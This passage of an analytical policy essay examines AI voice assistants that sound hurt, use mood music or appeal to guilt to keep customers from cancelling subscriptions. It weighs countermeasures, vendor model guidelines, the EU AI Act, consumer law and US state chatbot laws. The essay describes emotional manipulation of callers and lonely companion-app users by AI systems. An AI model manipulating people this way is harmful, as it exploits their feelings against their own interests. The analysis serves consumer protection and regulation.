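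To apply the rule, software would find where each option begins and ends in a generated reply, then measure each one's loudness, pitch and speed. If "go ahead" came out three decibels quieter than "pause for a month", the software would generate the reply again. This would catch a voice that falters on one option and brightens on the other, but not one that sounds equally hurt throughout. Exact equality would also sound strange, because English speakers usually raise their pitch on the first of two alternatives and lower it on the second. A sensible rule would therefore allow some variation and swap the order at random between callers. The measure adds little burden apart from a short delay when the software has to try again.

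A stricter measure is to use a neutral voice, without music, whenever a customer pays or cancels. The assistant could chat in any tone until the user asked to cancel the meal subscription, and would then read a short fixed script. Owens and colleagues' survey included a plain exchange in which the assistant said when the benefits would end, asked for confirmation and cancelled. All of the roughly two dozen people who rated it found it unproblematic. When the assistant sent the user to a website instead, 39% found that problematic. These ratings concern the steps of the exchange more than the tone, but they suggest that people do not mind cancelling without hearing a sales pitch.

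Owens and colleagues also describe a reply in which the assistant cancels at once and then explains how to undo it. This would protect the meal company's customers better than a neutral voice, because they would hear the voice only after the cancellation had gone through. The company could still mention the month's pause afterwards. It would lose some customers who would have been glad of the pause, and a few people would cancel by mistake.

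Neutral delivery can backfire. An assistant that chats warmly but turns flat when a user says "cancel" may sound offended, which is the effect the company is supposed to avoid. Using the same plain voice when people sign up would make the change less pointed.

### Limits on expression and on the use of distress

Companies that sell speech models could limit how much emotion a voice can express. OpenAI already restricts GPT-Live to predefined voices. A supplier could similarly block sobs or a wounded tone for customer-service accounts, so the meal company's instruction to sound hurt would have no effect.

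A limit on pitch or speed cannot separate a hurt voice from a kind one, because sad and tender speech are so alike acoustically that a limit strict enough to exclude one would remove much of the other. A limit based on purpose would work better, but the supplier would have to find out what its customers are doing, and some would lie. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers escapes the supplier's limits.

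Another rule would stop companies from adapting to a caller's distress for commercial ends. The assistant could still slow down, repeat a sentence or pass the call to a person when someone sounds upset, but it could not use the same information to choose an offer, prolong the call or find the tone most likely to keep the customer. Engineers can enforce this by confining the emotion estimate to the part of the system that controls pace and clarity, and by deleting it when the call ends. They would also have to stop training the voice on cancellations, since that could teach it to sound hurt even without access to the estimate.

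On the subscription call, a user who says in a shaky voice that money is short would get the same offer as one who says so calmly. The company might fail to help someone who badly needs a discount, but it could offer the discount to everyone who says the boxes cost too much. It would then also avoid relying on emotion recognition, which makes many errors. Companion apps are harder to regulate this way because many of their users pay for comfort, and a comforted user is more likely to come back.

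### Controls, checks and disclosure

Dubiel and colleagues suggest letting people adjust the voice they hear. Pal reported that Google was testing such controls for its own assistant. For the subscription call, the user would need a setting that other companies' assistants had to follow, or a spoken command such as "talk plainly". Most people leave settings alone, so the default would matter more than the range of choices. People who enjoy a warm voice may also turn up the warmth and become easier to influence, although they would at least have chosen the voice themselves.

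Dubiel and colleagues also propose that systems encourage users to reconsider their decisions. That makes sense before a purchase, but companies commonly ask "Are you sure?" to keep customers from cancelling, and a company could present that question as a safeguard.

Audio-aware output checks would use a second model to analyze the assistant's speech and block any tone that breaks the rules. They have to work fast, because a full-duplex voice system plays the start of a sentence while it generates the rest. The checker could briefly hold back each fragment, but this would slow the conversation. If it instead let everything through and reviewed the recordings later, it would not help the person on the call.

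False alarms are another problem. Suppose the assistant sounds hurt on 1% of 100,000 calls, and the checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 800 hurt-sounding calls and 4,950 harmless ones, so only about 14% of its alarms would be correct. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the assistant repeat the sentence in a neutral voice. If a person has to listen to each flagged call, the company will soon want a less sensitive checker.

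Disclosure is the cheapest measure, but its effect depends on what the company discloses. Telling callers that a voice is artificial probably weakens its influence, since Fan and Liu found that people trusted a voice less when they believed it was AI-generated. Telling them that the speaker has a motive may do less. In Van Zant and Berger's experiment, telling listeners that a review was paid for did not reliably weaken the voice's influence.

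A more specific notice might work better. In Schwarz and Clore's study, gloomy weather stopped affecting people's answers once the interviewer had mentioned it. A company could similarly tell callers, "We use music on this line to create a relaxed mood." It is uncertain whether that would change how many people cancel, and callers who hear the same notice every week may stop paying attention. Most companies would be too embarrassed to give an honest notice about the hurt voice and would change the voice instead.

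### The objection that flat voices do harm

Critics can object that these limits would make speech worse for people who do not need protection. Dubiel and colleagues cite research in which monotonous, robotic voices reduced people's engagement, and they think expressive voices might help in therapy or mindfulness exercises. People who cannot see a screen may depend entirely on speech, and changes in pitch help them follow long sentences. People who cannot speak and use a synthetic voice have an even stronger claim, because a limit on sadness would leave them unable to sound sad at a funeral. Audiobooks and games also need voices that can express anger and grief.

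The best approach is to restrict emotional audio on particular occasions rather than restrict the models. Requiring a neutral voice for a cancellation script would affect only a few seconds of speech and leave audiobooks as expressive as before. Neutral speech can still have the pauses and stresses that make it clear. Listeners also do not always prefer more expressive voices. Dubiel and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which people found an older kind of synthetic voice more trustworthy than one that closely imitated a human speaker.

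Some people may need both protection from manipulation and access to expressive speech. Owens and colleagues note that people can't look away from a voice as they would from a screen, and they call for research on how manipulative design affects people with visual impairments. If a company's website is badly designed, a blind customer may be unable to use it to avoid an assistant that uses a pleading voice.

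The objection is hardest to answer where it concerns comfort. Suppose a widow calls to cancel her late husband's meal boxes. A rule that required a flat reply would be a bad one, because such a reply would be cruel. A better rule would let the assistant sound sorry about her loss but not about the cancellation. People can usually tell the two apart by ear, but software would often get it wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

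OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of 29 October 2026, which is built around five values. The most relevant here is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Making a caller feel guilty about an ordinary choice weakens that ability.

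The company might reply that the caller will regret losing the boxes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model may point out something the user has overlooked but should not act on its own guess about what the user would choose after more thought. Under this guidance, an assistant could mention the month's pause but could not justify pressing the point in a wounded tone.

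The Spec also contains red lines, which are OpenAI's commitments about how it will let people use its models. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ruled out "targeted or scaled" manipulation and uses that undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines have not changed since. Using an AI voice that sounds hurt on 100,000 calls might well count as scaled manipulation.

The Spec might not stop the meal company in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a default. The meal company counts as a developer, so its instruction to sound hurt could override that guidance unless OpenAI decided that the tone crossed a red line.

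OpenAI's announced additions cover areas such as context, oversight, agency and social norms, and apply to speech and music only by implication. Its February 2025 guidance was more specific about delivery. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a warm, empathetic default style and advice on presentation that extended to voice conversations. OpenAI has since removed most of its detailed style rules, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This helps users who ask for a plain voice more than those who never think to ask. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

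The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 addresses emotional appeals more directly. Claude may appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions.

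The hurt voice breaks these rules because nobody is hurt, so the appeal to guilt is inaccurate. But the constitution has no separate rules for voice or music. If a business has Claude write the reply and a different model read it aloud, the business can add the hurt tone afterward. Claude would have written an honest sentence without knowing how it would sound.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A model with a well-formed character might avoid a guilt-inducing tone that no rule mentions. But outsiders would find it easier to prove that a model broke a specific rule, because they could check a recording against it. Neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's gives the caller a legal right against the meal company.

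### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some AI manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To find a breach, a regulator has to establish several elements.

The ban covers anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The meal company uses one, so the ban can apply to it, and may also apply to the supplier of the speech model.

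For the ban to apply, the system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives audio that people cannot perceive as an example of a subliminal component. That example alone would mainly cover hidden messages like those that failed in Greenwald's tests. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also include sounds that listeners could hear but do not notice because they are very quiet or masked by other sounds. A faint piano under the assistant's voice might qualify.

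The recital covers subliminal techniques and also those that people notice but still cannot control or resist. The guidelines give, as one example of a manipulative technique, background audio that alters people's mood, such as by making them more anxious, and so influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm. The meal company therefore cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that callers can plainly hear the hurt voice, which means it is not subliminal. The company is also not necessarily safe if nobody asked for the hurt tone, because the Commission recognises that a system can pick up manipulative techniques during training.

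The technique must then have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The company would argue that its callers were fully informed, because the assistant truthfully told them it could cancel at once. A regulator could answer that an informed decision takes more than accurate facts, and that callers who feel guilty about hurting software are weighing a harm that does not exist. Either side could win, but the company's case is stronger if the voice has only a slight effect on each caller, because the impairment must be appreciable.

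The distortion must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If 55% of callers stay after hearing the hurt voice and 50% after the neutral one, nobody can tell which callers stayed because of the hurt voice. But the article refers to groups as well as individuals, so a randomised comparison could be strong evidence. The company may already have one in its product-test records.

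Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Suppose a caller who would have cancelled keeps her subscription for three more boxes at €50 each. She loses at most €150, and she gets the food. That loss is hard to call significant harm unless she is very poor.

A regulator could try adding up the losses. If the voice keeps 5,000 extra customers and each spends €150, the company takes €750,000 from people who would otherwise have left. The recital mentions harm that accumulates over time, and the Commission treats scale as relevant. However, its guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. This makes it difficult to count thousands of small losses as one large harm, and the hurt-sounding voice on the subscription call would probably not meet the requirement.

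The same recording could meet the test if a gambling app used it on someone trying to close an account, or a lender used it on a borrower about to refuse an expensive loan. A companion app that sounded heartbroken at every goodbye might harm a lonely user's mental health over several months, even if it cost them little money. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it has the same requirement of significant harm.

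In an example from the Commission's guidelines that is close to adaptive music, a streaming service infers its users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers this not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This suggests that it does not object to music that changes with the listener's mood, although the result might differ if the service used sadness to sell something. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the article means.

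Recital 29 also protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. Whether the hurt voice is legitimate in that sense depends largely on consumer law.

### Emotion recognition and marked audio

The AI Act has separate rules for software that estimates a caller's mood. It defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. Detecting that someone is whispering is not emotion recognition by itself, but inferring from their voice that they are sad is. Because the definition includes intentions, it might also cover software that uses a caller's hesitations to estimate how firmly they intend to cancel.

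Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not protect customers. In the Commission's example, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but the article does not stop it from tracking whether customers are angry or impatient. The meal company could therefore analyse its callers' voices, provided it told them and complied with data protection law.

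The Act also classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties in areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to postpone them. The table is current as of 5 December 2026 and reflects that agreement.

| Rule in the AI Act | Effect on the subscription call | Date it applies |
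|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Covers the hurt voice only if it causes significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | The caller must know, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | The company must say that it analyses the caller's mood | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic audio | The supplier must mark the voice, piano and kitchen sounds | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
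| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | None yet | 2 December 2027 |

Marking does little to prevent manipulation, because a machine-readable mark helps software trace where a recording came from but the caller cannot hear it. The Act also requires companies to disclose deepfakes, including audio that falsely appears authentic and resembles real people, objects or places. One could argue that this rule covers generated kitchen sounds if listeners take them for a real kitchen, although it was clearly not written with such background sounds in mind. The rule is lighter for evidently artistic works, so that a disclosure need not spoil a film.

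### EU consumer law and subliminal advertising

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a better fit for the subscription call because it does not require significant harm. An unfair practice need only be likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not have taken otherwise. The directive defines such decisions to include keeping a product and exercising a right under a contract, so it covers a decision to stay subscribed.

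The directive bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A company that controls the only way out of a contract has some power over the caller, but it is debatable whether a sad voice amounts to pressure. Disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract also count against a company, though the meal company can point out that its assistant offers to cancel in its first sentence.

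The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are banned whatever their effect. One is explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they do not buy. The drafters evidently regarded some appeals to guilt as unfair in themselves. But the ban covers explicit statements made to secure a purchase, and an assistant that sounds hurt when a caller tries to leave only implies that the caller is doing harm. The company would face much greater legal risk if the assistant said, "They'll switch me off if you leave."

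The average-consumer standard could also protect the company. Courts traditionally assumed that this consumer was reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and such a person might not take a hurt-sounding voice from a meal subscription service seriously. In *Compass Banca* (2024), however, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. When a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the directive applies the standard of an average member of that group, which could help lonely or elderly callers.

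Dubiel and colleagues cite earlier research that found a regulatory gap for voice agents, despite the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act prohibits manipulative interface design only on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not cover a company that sells its own meal boxes by telephone.

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive also bans subliminal techniques in commercial messages on television, on-demand video and video-sharing platforms. The directive defines these messages as images, with or without sound, so the ban does not cover telephone calls or advertisements in audio-only podcasts. An advertiser could break the ban by hiding a whisper under a video's music, but not by using a clearly audible voice that sounds hurt.

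Some national rules let customers cancel a subscription without hearing a voice assistant. Since July 2022, German law has required businesses that sell subscriptions online to provide a cancellation button on their websites. Using the button probably protects customers better than any rule about the assistant's tone.

### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. To show that an AI's heartbroken voice is deceptive, the FTC would have to argue that the tone implies a real injury. The company would reply that reasonable people know software doesn't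 feel heartbreak, and it would have a good chance of winning.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC accepts that a small loss to many people can be substantial, so adding up losses is easier than under the AI Act. But since 1980 its policy has been that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The company could also argue that a caller can avoid the injury by saying "cancel". The FTC would then need evidence that the voice made people much less likely to say it.

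Laws about subscriptions are more specific. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies selling subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2024, the FTC issued a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The FTC had already dropped a proposal to restrict offers meant to keep customers who were canceling, so even the full rule would not have restricted the offer of a month's pause.

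Enforcement can still be expensive for companies. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The settlement requires Amazon to let customers cancel easily, using the same method they used to sign up. In 2022, Owens and colleagues found that an Amazon smart speaker let them join Prime by voice but sent them to a website to cancel. Regulators can find such an obstacle by checking the steps of a conversation, but they can't detect a hurt tone of voice that way. Owens and colleagues urge regulators to consider voice explicitly in their work on manipulative design.

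California comes closer to regulating the call itself. Under its amended automatic renewal law, in force since July 2025, a company may make an offer to keep a customer who phones to cancel only if it first explains that the customer can complete the cancellation at any time by saying so. The law doesn't restrict the tone of the call, but it gives customers a quick way out if the company tries to make them feel guilty.

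Rules on artificial voices and hidden messages have little effect on the subscription call. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, so companies generally need consent before using them for automated sales calls. In the subscription call, however, the customer phones the company. The commission also told broadcasters in 1974 that subliminal messages were contrary to the public interest, but that policy does not cover telephone calls or apps.

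### State laws on companion chatbots

Several American states have gone further with chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one.

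California's chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to give a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and to have a procedure for suicidal users. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

A spoken reminder that the companion is artificial may weaken its influence, but three hours is a long time to wait for one. The research on farewells found that companion apps made emotional appeals when users were about to leave, and a lonely user could say goodbye several times a day without ever talking for three hours at a stretch. Neither law limits how sad the companion may sound when the user leaves, and both exclude software that businesses use only for customer service.

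Washington State adopted a law in 2026 that comes closer to addressing AI voices that sound hurt. From 1 January 2027, operators must take measures to keep companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors, such as simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a child wants to end the conversation or delete the account. Simulating distress doesn't require particular words, so the law could cover a voice that trembles while saying an ordinary goodbye. It would not protect an adult who phones to cancel a meal subscription.
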